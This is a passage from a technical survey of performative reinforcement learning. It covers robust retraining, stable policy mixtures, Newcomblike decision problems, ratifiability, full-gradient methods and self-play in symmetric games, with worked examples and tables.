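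Their method computes a more robust average at each gradient step. It finds the median of the values, keeps the fraction 1 − ε of them closest to it, and averages those. In the example, this average is 1. The learner needs this method only for the part of the gradient that contains rewards. Ordinary averaging is enough for the other part, which contains next states, because a false next state can change that part only by a limited amount.

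Pollatos and colleagues prove that, with a suitable penalty and enough rounds, retraining reaches a neighbourhood of the stable policy. The part of the error due to corruption is proportional to √ε, so halving that part requires reducing the adversary's share, ε, to a quarter. The learner must also keep trying every action in every state, which the algorithm ensures by adding a small constant to each visit count before computing the next policy.

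They tested the method on an 8 × 8 grid where the reward in each cell depended on how often the policy visited it. When 1% of the records were false, retraining with ordinary averages oscillated, and the oscillations grew with the size of the false rewards. Retraining with robust averages was almost unaffected. Raising the share of false records made both versions worse. The policy didn't change the transitions in this grid, so the experiment doesn't test the part of the problem that required the new proof.

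### Mixtures of policies

All of these guarantees limit how sharply the environment can respond. In supervised learning, Farina and Perdomo removed that limit by letting the learner choose at random among several models. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether a mixture of policies can do the same. The learner draws a policy at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. (If people respond to the mixture as a whole, as users might when a platform switches policies often, the analysis doesn't apply.)

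A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would have earned more, on average, in the environments that the mixture produced:

E[V(π, π)] ≥ E[V(π, π′)] for every policy π′, with π drawn from the mixture.

This is the direct counterpart of a stable mixture of models. Farina and Perdomo's proof relied on algorithms that do nearly as well as the best fixed model on any sequence of data. As Mandal points out, matching the best fixed policy takes much more computation and data when the transitions change from round to round.

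Mandal therefore also defines a weaker property, local stability. The gain from switching from π to π′ in a given environment is a sum over states. Each term is the advantage of choosing as π′ does in that state and then continuing with π, weighted by how often π′ visits the state. Local stability uses the same advantages but weights them by how often π visits the state. It therefore measures whether small changes to the deployed policies would help, but does not account for the different states a very different policy would reach.

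The two properties are equivalent for a single policy that visits every state, because a policy that can't be improved by changing its choice in any one state is the best policy for that environment. They can differ for a mixture, where a change may help in one environment and hurt in another.

Local stability is achievable in every environment, however abruptly it responds. After each deployment, the learner multiplies the probability of each action a in state s by

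exp(η·w(s)·Q(s, a))

and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here w(s) is the share of discounted time that the deployed policy spent in s, Q(s, a) is the value of taking a there and then following that policy, and η is a step size. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an equal mixture of the first T policies is within

√(S·ln A/(2T))/(1 − γ)²

of local stability. With ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, about 69,000 deployments guarantee a gap of at most 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible total reward.

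A version of the algorithm estimates w and Q from samples, but the learner must be able to start an episode from any state and action it chooses. This is easy in a simulator, but a bank, for example, can't put a customer into arrears to observe the outcome.

### The survival chain

Sometimes no mixture is globally stable. Mandal proves this with a "survival chain", an example generated by the AI model Fable 5, according to the paper's acknowledgements. The learner chooses action 1 or 2 at each of a series of stages and receives rewards only after surviving them all. There are two possible environments. In the simplest version, which has two stages, action 1 is always safe and action 2 always fatal in environment A, and the reverse is true in environment B. Deploying a policy produces whichever environment that policy is less likely to survive.

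If the policy takes action 1 with probability x at the first stage and y at the second, it survives with probability xy in A and (1 − x)(1 − y) in B. The smaller of these is at most ¼. A policy that always takes action 1 always survives in A and never in B, and a policy that always takes action 2 does the opposite, so the average of their survival probabilities is ½ in either environment. Whatever mixture the learner deploys, at least one of these two policies would have survived at least half the time in the environments the mixture produced, while the mixture itself survives at most a quarter of the time.

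The same chain has mixtures that are as close to locally stable as one likes. Let the learner choose equally between two policies, one that takes action 1 slightly more than half the time at both stages and one that takes it slightly less. The first produces B and the second produces A. The approximate chances of survival are:

| Policy followed in both environments | In A | In B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
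| Either action with probability ½ at both stages | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Action 1 at the first stage, then either with probability ½ | ½ | 0 | ¼ |
| Action 1 at both stages | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Action 2 at both stages | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Changing both stages the same way helps on average, because the chance of survival in A doubles twice while in B it can't fall below zero. Changing only one stage doesn't help, because the gain in A equals the loss in B. Local stability depends only on the separate effects of the two changes, so it doesn't reflect the gain from making them together. That gain can't occur with a single stage. It also doesn't occur in a supervised model, which makes one prediction per example, so its choices don't multiply in this way.

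### When transitions vary only a little

Mandal recovers an approximate form of global stability by limiting how much the transitions can vary. The transition probabilities under every policy must be within ε_P of the same fixed set of probabilities. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences in next-state probabilities, for the state and action where that sum is largest. Within this limit, the transitions may change with the policy however abruptly, and the rewards may depend on the policy in any way.

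The learner uses the same update as before but without the factor w(s). An equal mixture of the first T policies then has a global gap of at most

√(ln A/(2T))/(1 − γ)² + γε_P/(1 − γ)³.

Limiting how much the transitions respond to the policy keeps any rival policy's visits nearly the same in every environment, so the learner can add up the rival's advantages with nearly fixed weights. The first term vanishes as T grows, but the second remains. If only the rewards respond to the policy, ε_P is zero and the gap can be made as small as desired. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.001, the second term is 0.9, out of a maximum total reward of 10. With ε_P = 0.01, it is 9, which makes the guarantee almost worthless.

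Some error is unavoidable, though possibly far less than this. In a two-stage survival chain with milder risks, which satisfies the condition, every mixture has a gap of at least γ²ε_P²/(4(1 − γ)), or about 0.000002 when ε_P = 0.001. Mandal also proves a larger lower bound, γε_P/(8(1 − γ)), or about 0.001, in an example where one of K actions is better than the rest until the learner takes it at least half the time, and the learner isn't told which one. This bound applies only to learners that have sampled at most K/(24ε_P²) trajectories, about 830,000 when K is 20. It reflects the difficulty of finding the better action, because a learner that was told which one it was could get arbitrarily close to global stability by mixing policies that take it just over and just under half the time.

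## Do ordinary reinforcement learners reach the stable policy or the best one?

Mandal and colleagues designed their retraining method for environments that respond to the policy. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume a fixed environment. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when these algorithms run in an environment that responds.

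In one of their examples, the maker of a self-driving car compares a careful driving style with an aggressive one by choosing between them at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same way every day. The careful style wins because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer trips. Once many such cars are on the road and known to be careful, other drivers start cutting them off. Trips then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial missed this effect because other drivers' expectations stayed the same throughout it, whereas deploying the careful style changes them.

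### Newcomblike decision processes

Bell and colleagues model such cases as Newcomblike decision processes, which are Markov decision processes whose rewards R(s, a, π) and transition probabilities T(s, a, π) depend on the state s, the action a and the policy π. Each fixed π determines an ordinary Markov decision process, so a Newcomblike decision process is an environment map in different notation. The environment can respond to the policy in any way. The other drivers don't have to choose a best response, as followers in a Stackelberg game do, and they may misjudge the car's policy.

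The name comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to one-box, and left it empty otherwise.

In the version by Bell and colleagues, the predictor knows the player's policy but not the random draw that decides the action. The transparent box contains 5, and the opaque box contains 10 with probability p, where p is the policy's probability of one-boxing. They consider this realistic for software, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

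One-boxing therefore pays 10p on average, and two-boxing pays 5 + 10p. The policy as a whole earns

p·10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| ½ | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing in every row, but a policy earns more the less often it two-boxes. The best policy always one-boxes and earns 10. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is best given that the policy is in force. The only ratifiable policy here always two-boxes and earns 5.

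### What an ordinary policy gradient leaves out

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that seems to increase its value. To see which direction that is here, let p be the policy that the predictor responds to and q the policy that chooses the boxes. The value of q in the environment that p produces is

V(p, q) = 5 + 10p − 5q.

The slope is −5 in q and +10 in p. When a learner changes its policy, p and q change together, so the true slope is +5. An ordinary policy gradient includes only the −5, so it moves the learner towards two-boxing. The missing +10 corresponds to the steering term in supervised learning.

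The omission is harmless in a fixed environment. The log-probability of a sequence of states and actions is a sum of policy terms and environment terms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the environment terms drop out of the gradient because the transition probabilities don't depend on the policy's parameters. A learner can therefore improve its policy from samples without knowing how the environment works. If the environment responds to the policy, the gradients of those terms are no longer zero, but the standard algorithm still leaves them out.

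Mandal proves that a single policy is locally stable exactly when this incomplete gradient shows no improvement in any direction that keeps the probabilities valid. If the policy visits every state, local stability is the same as performative stability. An ordinary policy-gradient learner therefore searches for the stable policy, even when it redeploys after every step and always trains on fresh data.

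### Where value-based learners can settle

Bell and colleagues prove a similar result for value-based learners, which keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. In Q-learning, a step that pays r and leads to state s′ changes the estimate to

(1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)],

where α is a learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. A softmax learner then takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). The temperature τ falls over time, so the learner increasingly favours the action with the highest estimate.

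In Newcomb's problem, the correct reward estimate is always 5 higher for two-boxing than for one-boxing. A softmax learner with correct estimates therefore two-boxes more often as its temperature τ falls, and this lowers its reward. At a very high temperature, it one-boxes half the time and earns 7.5. At τ = 5 it one-boxes 27% of the time and earns 6.3, and at τ = 1 it one-boxes less than 1% of the time and earns 5.03.

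The theorem of Bell and colleagues covers any value-based learner that meets two conditions:

- The probability that it takes an action with a nearly maximal estimate approaches 1.
- If its policy converges, its estimates converge to the correct values for that policy.

If such a learner's policy converges, the limit is ratifiable in every state that the learner keeps visiting. If the limit included an action that was worse than another, given the limit policy, the estimates would eventually reflect the difference and the learner would stop taking the worse action. For learners that store a separate estimate for each state and action, the second condition holds if the environment responds continuously, the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and its learning rates are suitable.

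Ratifiability and performative stability are nearly the same property. If a policy is ratifiable in every state, changing its action in any single state would not improve it, so it is stable. A stable policy must also be ratifiable in every state it visits, since a better action there would give a better policy. Retraining and value-based learning can therefore end at the same policies, except for the actions chosen in states that the policy never reaches.

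A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies even when several actions tie for best and any mixture of them is equally good.

### How much can ratifiability cost?

In Newcomb's problem, the ratifiable policy gets half as much reward as the best one. The gap is much larger in another example from Bell and colleagues, where action 1 gives a reward of 1 − 100(p − ½)² and action 2 gives −100(p − ½)², with p the probability of action 1. The best policy has p = 0.505 and gets an expected reward of about 0.50. Since action 1's reward is always 1 higher than action 2's, the only ratifiable policy has p = 1, and it gets −24.

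A learner that stops exploring can sometimes settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable. The theorem then requires only that the actions the policy still takes be equally good, which Bell and colleagues call weak ratifiability. Every deterministic policy has this property, including always one-boxing. For example, a learner might try two-boxing only while its policy rarely one-boxes, and so value it at about 5. If it later switches to one-boxing and receives 10 each time, it has no reason to switch back unless it tries two-boxing again and receives 15. In the example with p = 0.505, less exploration wouldn't help, because the best policy takes both actions and they are never equally good.

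### Learners that never settle

A learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In *Death in Damascus*, a story from the decision theorists Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and kill a traveller if they are in the same city. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, Death knows the traveller's policy and picks each city with the probability that the policy gives it. If survival is worth 10 and the traveller stays in Damascus with probability p, the expected value is 10(1 − p) for staying, 10p for fleeing to Aleppo, and 20p(1 − p) for the policy as a whole. The best policy is p = ½, with an expected value of 5, and it is also the only ratifiable one.

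An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and another action otherwise (here ε is the exploration rate, not the sensitivity). As ε shrinks, the learner becomes nearly certain to choose one particular city each day, so its policy cannot converge to p = ½. It may still spend equal time in both cities by moving whenever its estimate for the current city falls below the other's. But Death responds to each day's policy, so the learner still earns almost nothing. Bell and colleagues prove that, in single-state problems, the shares of time spent on each action can converge only if every action with a positive share earns the same reward when the learner always takes it. Here, always choosing the same city earns zero, whichever city it is.

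Softmax learners can mix evenly, but they also fail in some environments. Bell and colleagues construct a "Repellor Problem" with three actions, in which choosing each with probability one third is the only ratifiable policy. Near that policy, each action's reward includes a bonus of about five times the action's probability. If one action becomes slightly more likely than the others, its reward becomes higher than theirs, so the learner takes it more often and moves away from the even mixture. Under mild conditions, the policy of a softmax learner that keeps exploring almost surely never converges. The even mixture is also the best policy, with a reward of about 2.03, whereas a policy that gives at least one action a probability below ¼ gets less than ⅓.

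Bell and colleagues tested how often learners converge in simple problems. One is an asymmetric *Death in Damascus*, in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. The best policy, again the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The softmax learner's temperature after n steps was n^(−α), and they did at least 20,000 runs for each value of α. Learners reliably reached the mixed policy if the temperature fell slowly enough, and the success rate changed visibly at α = 0.5. If the temperature falls too quickly, a learner can get stuck choosing one city before its estimates are accurate.

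In another experiment, learners played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who picked each move with the same probability as they did. A win was worth 1 and a loss −10. Softmax learners showed no sign of settling in five runs. In five runs with ε-greedy learners, the share of time spent on rock kept oscillating, with ever longer periods. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that neither kind of learner converges in this game. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which loses 3 per round on average. Always playing the same move would do better, because every round would be a draw.

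Those learners were simple, but *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar failure in widely used deep learning algorithms. In its "Tempting Button" environment, a quarter of the rooms contain a button. The learner gets a reward of 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. In a room without a button, the learner's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment simulates what a copy of the learner would do if there were a button, and the reward is −1 if the copy would push it and 1 if it wouldn't.

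A learner that pushes a share b of the buttons earns ½ − b per room on average. More pushing increases the reward in rooms with a button, at a rate of 0.5, but lowers the reward elsewhere at a rate of 1.5. After 100,000 steps, the average rewards were as follows:

| Learner | Average reward per room |
|---|---|
| Always pushes | −0.50 |
| A2C (policy gradient) | −0.498 |
| DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) | −0.467 |
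| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| PPO (policy gradient) | −0.242 |
| Never pushes | +0.50 |

PPO did best of the four, but its average still corresponds to pushing about 74% of the buttons.

### Is ratifiability a requirement of rational choice?

Ratifiability describes where learners stop, but some philosophers also consider it a requirement for rational decisions. Bell and colleagues roughly summarize this view, called ratificationism, as holding that a decision is rational only if no other act would have higher expected utility for someone who has already made that decision. They apply it to learners by treating the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act.

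The principle has some appeal because once someone settles on a decision that isn't ratifiable, another option looks better. A player who has settled on one-boxing can expect the opaque box to be full, but taking both boxes would add the contents of the transparent one. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it causes, recommends two-boxing for this reason. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what one should expect on learning that it was chosen. It recommends one-boxing because players who one-box usually leave with the million.

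*Death in Damascus* raises a different difficulty for the principle. A traveller who can't randomize has no ratifiable option, because deciding on either city gives them a reason to go to the other, but they must still choose one. Bell and colleagues take no side and note that decision theorists still debate the question.

Causal reasoning favours two-boxing once the boxes are in place, but it favours one-boxing for a programmer who chooses the policy before the predictor examines it, because choosing p = 1 can cause the opaque box to be full. Alexander and colleagues also consider one-boxing clearly optimal once the problem is written as a process that responds to the policy. A value-based learner compares actions under the policy already in force, so its position is much like that of a player facing boxes that the predictor has already filled.

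A learner that assigns values to whole policies makes the programmer's comparison instead. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners end up with the policy that has the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small agent that keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment and picks the policy with the best worst-case value. The paper reports that the agent chooses optimally in Newcomb's problem, but it handles only problems without states, and its designers supply a model of the type of environment it faces.

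### Finding the best policy by deploying variations

A learner can also keep the gradient method and estimate the whole gradient. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) does this by testing small changes to the policy. The learner picks a random direction u, deploys the policies π + δu and π − δu for some small δ, and measures each policy's value in the environment it produces. The difference between the two values, divided by 2δ, estimates the slope in that direction. The learner repeats this for many directions, combines the results into an estimate of the gradient, and moves towards the policy that is best according to the estimated gradient.

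In Newcomb's problem, a learner at p = 0.5 could deploy p = 0.6, which earns 8, and p = 0.4, which earns 7. Dividing the difference of 1 by 0.2 gives the true slope, 5, and the learner can do this without knowing there is a predictor.

Following the full gradient could still lead to a poor policy, because the value can have several peaks. Chen and Huang rule this out by adding a bonus for randomness, −λ·log π(a | s), to the reward at each step. They prove that any policy at which the full gradient indicates no further improvement is optimal for the reward with this bonus, under three conditions:

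- The rewards and transitions change smoothly, and at a limited rate, as the policy changes.
- Every policy spends at least some fixed share of its discounted time in each state.
- The bonus weight λ is large enough relative to the environment's response.

The number of policies the learner has to evaluate grows roughly as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the allowed distance from the optimal value. Halving Δ multiplies the number by at least 16.

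Meeting the condition on λ can lower the reward a policy earns. If the rewards in Newcomb's problem are scaled to between 0 and 1 and future rewards get no weight, Chen and Huang's formula requires λ to be at least about 3.8. With a bonus that large, the policy that maximizes reward plus bonus one-boxes only 52% of the time and earns 7.6 on the original scale. A much smaller bonus would work in this problem, because the objective has a single peak for any positive λ. With λ = 0.05, the best policy one-boxes 99.9% of the time.

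Chen and Huang tested the method in a simulated environment with five states and four actions, where the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy takes it. A policy that mixes the actions evenly earns ¼ per step, less than any other policy, and one that always takes the same action in each state earns 1. Both their method and retraining started from the even mixture, which put retraining at a disadvantage. Retraining stayed there because that policy is stable, while the new method found policies with a higher value. The new method evaluated about 800,000 policies, and the simulation computed their values without sampling noise.

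### Adding the missing terms

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, calculate the environment's part of the gradient instead of measuring it through trial deployments. The full gradient is the expected value of a sum over time steps t, in which each step contributes γ^t times

A(s_t, a_t)·∇log π(a_t | s_t) + ∇r_π(s_t, a_t) + γV(s_{t+1})·∇log P_π(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

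Here V(s) is the policy's value from state s in its own environment, and the advantage A is how much better an action is there than the policy's average. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second is the policy's effect on the rewards, and the third is its effect on where each action leads. In Newcomb's problem the three terms are −5, +10 and 0.

The published formula weights the transition term by A(s_t, a_t). Taken literally, this would make the term average to zero, because any increase in the probability of one next state is matched by an equal total decrease in the probabilities of the others. The weight has to depend on the next state, as it does in PePG, the algorithm that Basu and colleagues derive from the formula, because PePG uses the return observed in each trajectory.

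PePG's added terms depend on how the rewards and transition probabilities change with the policy's parameters. As in supervised learning, a single deployment doesn't show this, so Basu and colleagues assume a differentiable formula for the environment's response. In their main example, rewards are linear in the policy's parameters and transitions follow an exponential-family distribution.

PePG's theorems leave a gap that doesn't shrink with more training, although the abstract states that PePG converges to performatively optimal policies. In the main example, the theorems allow a policy at which the full gradient is zero to fall short of the best value by R/(1 − γ), where all rewards lie between −R and R. Total reward must lie between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), so the permitted shortfall is half of that range. Basu and colleagues suggest that such a gap may be inherent in performative reinforcement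 learning. Chen and Huang's guarantee has no such gap, but it requires a sufficiently large λ and applies to the reward with the bonus.

Basu and colleagues compared PePG with the sample version of repeated retraining and with mixed delayed retraining in a simulated grid world, using 20 runs of 1,000 iterations. PePG reached an average return of about 18, or 11 with a bonus for randomness. The return from repeated retraining stayed near zero, and mixed delayed retraining improved little. The policy from repeated retraining had almost stopped changing, while PePG's was still changing noticeably between iterations.

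These results fit the view that a learner can lose much of its reward by seeking stability. They don't show how much of PePG's advantage comes from the two added terms, because the comparison didn't include an ordinary policy gradient. Both retraining methods also penalize concentrated visits, and that penalty can lower the return even in an environment that doesn't respond to the policy.

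## Is self-play a case of performative prediction?

In self-play, a learner trains in a game whose other players are current or past copies of itself. A program that learns rock-paper-scissors this way meets more paper as soon as it plays more paper, so its policy determines its training data. The definitions of performative prediction carry over directly if the opponent is an exact copy of the current policy and the game is symmetric, meaning that both players have the same moves and payoffs. (A game with unequal roles, such as chess, becomes symmetric if the learner plays each side half the time.)

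Let u(φ, π) be the expected payoff of a player who follows φ against a player who follows π. Deploying π puts π in the opponent's seat, so u(φ, π) is the value of a candidate φ in the environment that π produces. Substituting it into the earlier definitions gives the following translation:

| Performative prediction | Self-play in a symmetric game |
|---|---|
| Deployed model | Current policy π |
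| Data that the model produces | Moves of an opponent who follows π |
| Loss of a candidate φ on those data | −u(φ, π) |
| Performative risk | −u(π, π) |
| Retraining | Switching to a best response to the last policy, again and again |
| Performatively stable | Symmetric Nash equilibrium: u(π, π) ≥ u(φ, π) for every φ |
| Performatively optimal | Highest payoff against a copy: u(π, π) ≥ u(φ, φ) for every φ |

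Bell and colleagues state that, against an opponent who follows the same policy in a symmetric game, π is ratifiable, or stable, if and only if (π, π) is a Nash equilibrium. The rest of the table and the calculations for particular games below follow from the definitions. Bell and colleagues' existence theorem for ratifiable policies also applies, because the payoffs change continuously with the opponent's probabilities, so every symmetric game with finitely many moves has at least one stable policy.

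A learner in self-play knows exactly how its opponent will respond to a new policy, because the opponent adopts that policy too. The learner can therefore calculate the steering term without trial deployments, which makes self-play easier in this respect than lending, where a bank has to find out how borrowers respond to its model. Whether the steering term is useful depends on the game.

### What is the optimal policy worth?

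In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so u(φ, π) = −u(π, φ). Setting φ equal to π gives u(π, π) = 0 for every policy. Every policy is therefore performatively optimal, even one that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, and a learner can't improve its payoff against its own copy. Stability still separates good policies from bad ones. If π is stable, no opponent can earn more than zero against it on average, so π doesn't lose to anyone on average. The main complaint about stable models in supervised learning is that they may do far worse than the optimal model, which can't happen in these games.

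The complaint returns in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. Defecting pays more against either choice, so the only stable policy always defects, and it earns 1 against its copy. A policy that cooperates with probability p earns

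u(p, p) = 1 + 3p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1. The optimal policy always cooperates and earns 3. An ordinary learner misses it for the same reason that it two-boxes in Newcomb's problem: it compares actions under the policy already in force.

The optimal policy earns 0 against an opponent who defects, so it's a good choice only for a player who will play against copies of itself. The optimal policy also isn't always full cooperation. If a defector earned 8 from a cooperator instead of 5, the optimal policy would cooperate three quarters of the time and earn 3.25 on average.

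Bell and colleagues' coordination game has three stable policies. Both players earn 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if they choose differently. Against a copy that chooses a with probability p, choosing a earns 2p and choosing b earns 1 − p. These are equal at p = ⅓, so the stable policies are always choosing a, always choosing b, and a mixed policy that chooses a one third of the time. Retraining from any p above ⅓ leads to always choosing a, which earns 2, and retraining from any p below ⅓ leads to always choosing b, which earns 1. If the starting p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the learner ends up always choosing b a third of the time. The mixed policy earns only ⅔, less than any other policy earns against its own copy.

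The steering term accounts for the differences between these games. In self-play, the fitting term comes from changing the learner's own policy, and the steering term comes from changing the copy's. Since these are payoffs rather than losses, the learner follows the gradient upward.

| Game | Fitting term | Steering term | Slope of u(π, π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any symmetric zero-sum game | g | −g | 0 |
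| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with probability p | −1 − p | 4 − p | 3 − 2p |
| Coordination game, choosing a with probability p | 3p − 1 | 3p − 1 | 6p − 2 |

In a zero-sum game, the learner's copy improves along with it and cancels any gain, so the learner makes progress only because ordinary training leaves out the steering term. In the prisoner's dilemma, the steering term is larger than the fitting term and points the other way, so leaving it out moves the learner towards defection. In the coordination game, the players always receive the same payoff and the two terms are equal. Ordinary gradient steps therefore move in the right direction at half the full slope. The optimal policy is also stable, though a learner may still end up at the lower local maximum.

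### Policies with a memory

Which policies are stable also depends on what information policies can use. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a prisoner's dilemma repeated many times. If one player always copies the other's last move, the other can do no better in the long run than to play the same way. Starting from cooperation, two such players each earn 3 per round. A player who always defects against the copier earns 5 once and then 1 per round, and one who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 2.5. Cooperation is then both stable and optimal. But always defecting remains stable too, and the repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, so it is hard to predict what a learner will do from stability alone.

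DiGiovanni and Zell also describe learning algorithms designed to earn a high reward against copies. In the S-Algorithm, each copy keeps an aspiration level, which it gradually moves towards the payoffs it receives. It repeats its last move if the payoff was at least as high as the aspiration, and otherwise explores. The aspirations start high and fall slowly. In the prisoner's dilemma, once both players' aspirations are between 1 and 3, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both, and they keep cooperating once they happen upon it. The algorithm doesn't need to know the other player's payoffs, but the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of players.

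### Why repeated best responses go round in circles

The convergence theorem for retraining requires a strongly convex loss, and payoffs in a game don't provide one. A player's expected payoff is the average of the payoffs of its possible moves, weighted by their probabilities:

u(φ, π) = Σ φ(a)·u(a, π), summed over the moves a.

This is linear in φ, so the curvature γ is zero and εβ/γ can't be less than 1, however weak the response. In a game with several steps, the payoff is linear in the probabilities of complete plans. A linear function is highest at a corner, so the best response is always a single move unless moves are tied.

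Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors for 2 points, the other wins are worth 1, and the loser loses what the winner gains. A learner that starts with rock retrains to paper, then to scissors, then to rock again, and never stops. Over each cycle, it plays each move a third of the time. But this average isn't stable either, because an opponent who always plays rock gains an average of (0 − 1 + 2)/3 = ⅓ point per game against it.

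In the stable policy, the three moves must all earn zero. If r, p and s are the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, then

- rock earns 2s − p,
- paper earns r − s,
- scissors earns p − 2r.

All three are zero only if s = r and p = 2r, so the learner plays rock ¼ of the time, paper ½ and scissors ¼. The extra point for rock makes paper more common than in the ordinary game, because paper beats rock, and makes rock less common.

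A penalty of (λ/2)·Σ φ(a)² on the learner's probabilities adds the missing curvature. In this game, retraining then stops cycling and converges for any λ above about 2.31. At λ = 3, it converges to roughly 37% rock, 40% paper and 23% scissors. This policy is still exploitable, since an opponent who always plays paper earns an average of 0.14 per game against it.

### Averages that no opponent can exploit

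The earlier result on stable mixtures doesn't require curvature, and in zero-sum self-play it has a simple meaning. A mixture of policies is stable if

E[u(π, π)] ≥ E[u(φ, π)] for every φ, with π drawn from the mixture.

The left side is zero. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the right side equals u(φ, π̄), where π̄ is the average of the policies in the mixture. The condition becomes u(φ, π̄) ≤ 0 for every φ. A mixture is therefore stable exactly when no opponent can exploit its average strategy, which makes that average a symmetric Nash equilibrium. The individual policies can be as simple as "always rock", provided the opponent can't tell which one the learner has drawn.

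A learner can reach such an average by changing what it trains on. In fictitious play, which the game theorist George Brown introduced in *Iterative Solutions of Games by Fictitious Play* (1951), each player chooses a best response to the average of all the opponent's past moves. In self-play those are the learner's own past moves, so fictitious play is retraining on the full history, which Farina and Perdomo identify with follow-the-leader. Starting from rock in the modified game, and staying with the current move whenever two moves tie, the learner's average develops like this:

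| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Most an opponent can earn per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11% | 44% | 44% | 0.444 |
| 49 | 18% | 49% | 33% | 0.163 |
| 225 | 22% | 50% | 28% | 0.071 |
| 961 | 23% | 50% | 27% | 0.033 |

Quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves what an opponent can earn against the average policy. The current policy never settles, because it keeps switching from one move to another, though it stays on each move for longer as play continues. Anyone who wants the unexploitable strategy therefore has to play the average policy rather than the latest one.

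The learner's total payoff against its copies is always zero, so its regret is the total that the best single move would have earned against all of them. Dividing this regret by the number of rounds gives the last column of the table. So in a zero-sum game, a self-play learner has no regret exactly when its average play is unexploitable.

However, follow-the-leader isn't a no-regret algorithm for payoffs like these. An opponent who knew the learner's rule could work out its next move and beat it every round. The convergence in the table follows instead from Julia Robinson's proof in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that the averages approach equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game if both players use fictitious play.

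A learner that must handle opponents who don't follow the rule can instead use the exponential update from Mandal's algorithm for performative reinforcement learning. The standard regret bound for this update guarantees a gap of 0.033 in the modified game after about 7,900 rounds, against any sequence of opponents. Fictitious play reached the same gap in 961 rounds, but that result applies only when it plays against itself.

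### Training against past copies

Fictitious play also fits the framework in which the response depends on past models. Suppose the learner draws its opponents from a pool of all its past policies. Adding the policy of round t changes the pool's average from D_{t−1} to

D_t = (1 − 1/t)·D_{t−1} + (1/t)·π_t.

This is Brown, Hod and Kalemaj's rule for a population in which only a share κ responds to each new model, except that κ shrinks over time, from ½ in the second round to 1/100 in the hundredth. If κ stayed at 0.2, every new policy would pull the pool a fifth of the way towards a single move, so the pool could never settle at ¼, ½ and ¼. In an earlier example, retraining converged with a fixed κ because the response was slow, but there the best fit changed smoothly with the data.

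### Stable mixtures outside zero-sum games

If a game isn't zero-sum, the average of a stable mixture may not be an equilibrium. In the coordination game, suppose the learner chooses between "always a" and "always b" with equal probability, and its copy follows whichever policy it chose. They always match, so the learner earns 1.5 on average. Always choosing a against the same opponents would earn 1 and always choosing b would earn ½, so the mixture is stable. But the average strategy, which chooses a and b equally often, is not an equilibrium, because a earns twice as much as b against an opponent who independently plays that strategy. The mixture is stable because both players act on the same random draw, much as drivers at a crossing act on the same traffic light. Game theorists call such a mixture a coarse correlated equilibrium.

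Mixing policies doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. Switching to defection raises the learner's payoff by p + p² against a copy that cooperates with probability p, so a mixture is stable only if all its policies always defect. Such a learner has no regret and earns 1 per game. DiGiovanni and Zell make a related objection to regret as a standard for self-play. They consider comparison with the best fixed action too weak when the designer controls both players and could make them cooperate, though it makes sense against an adversary or an unpredictable environment.

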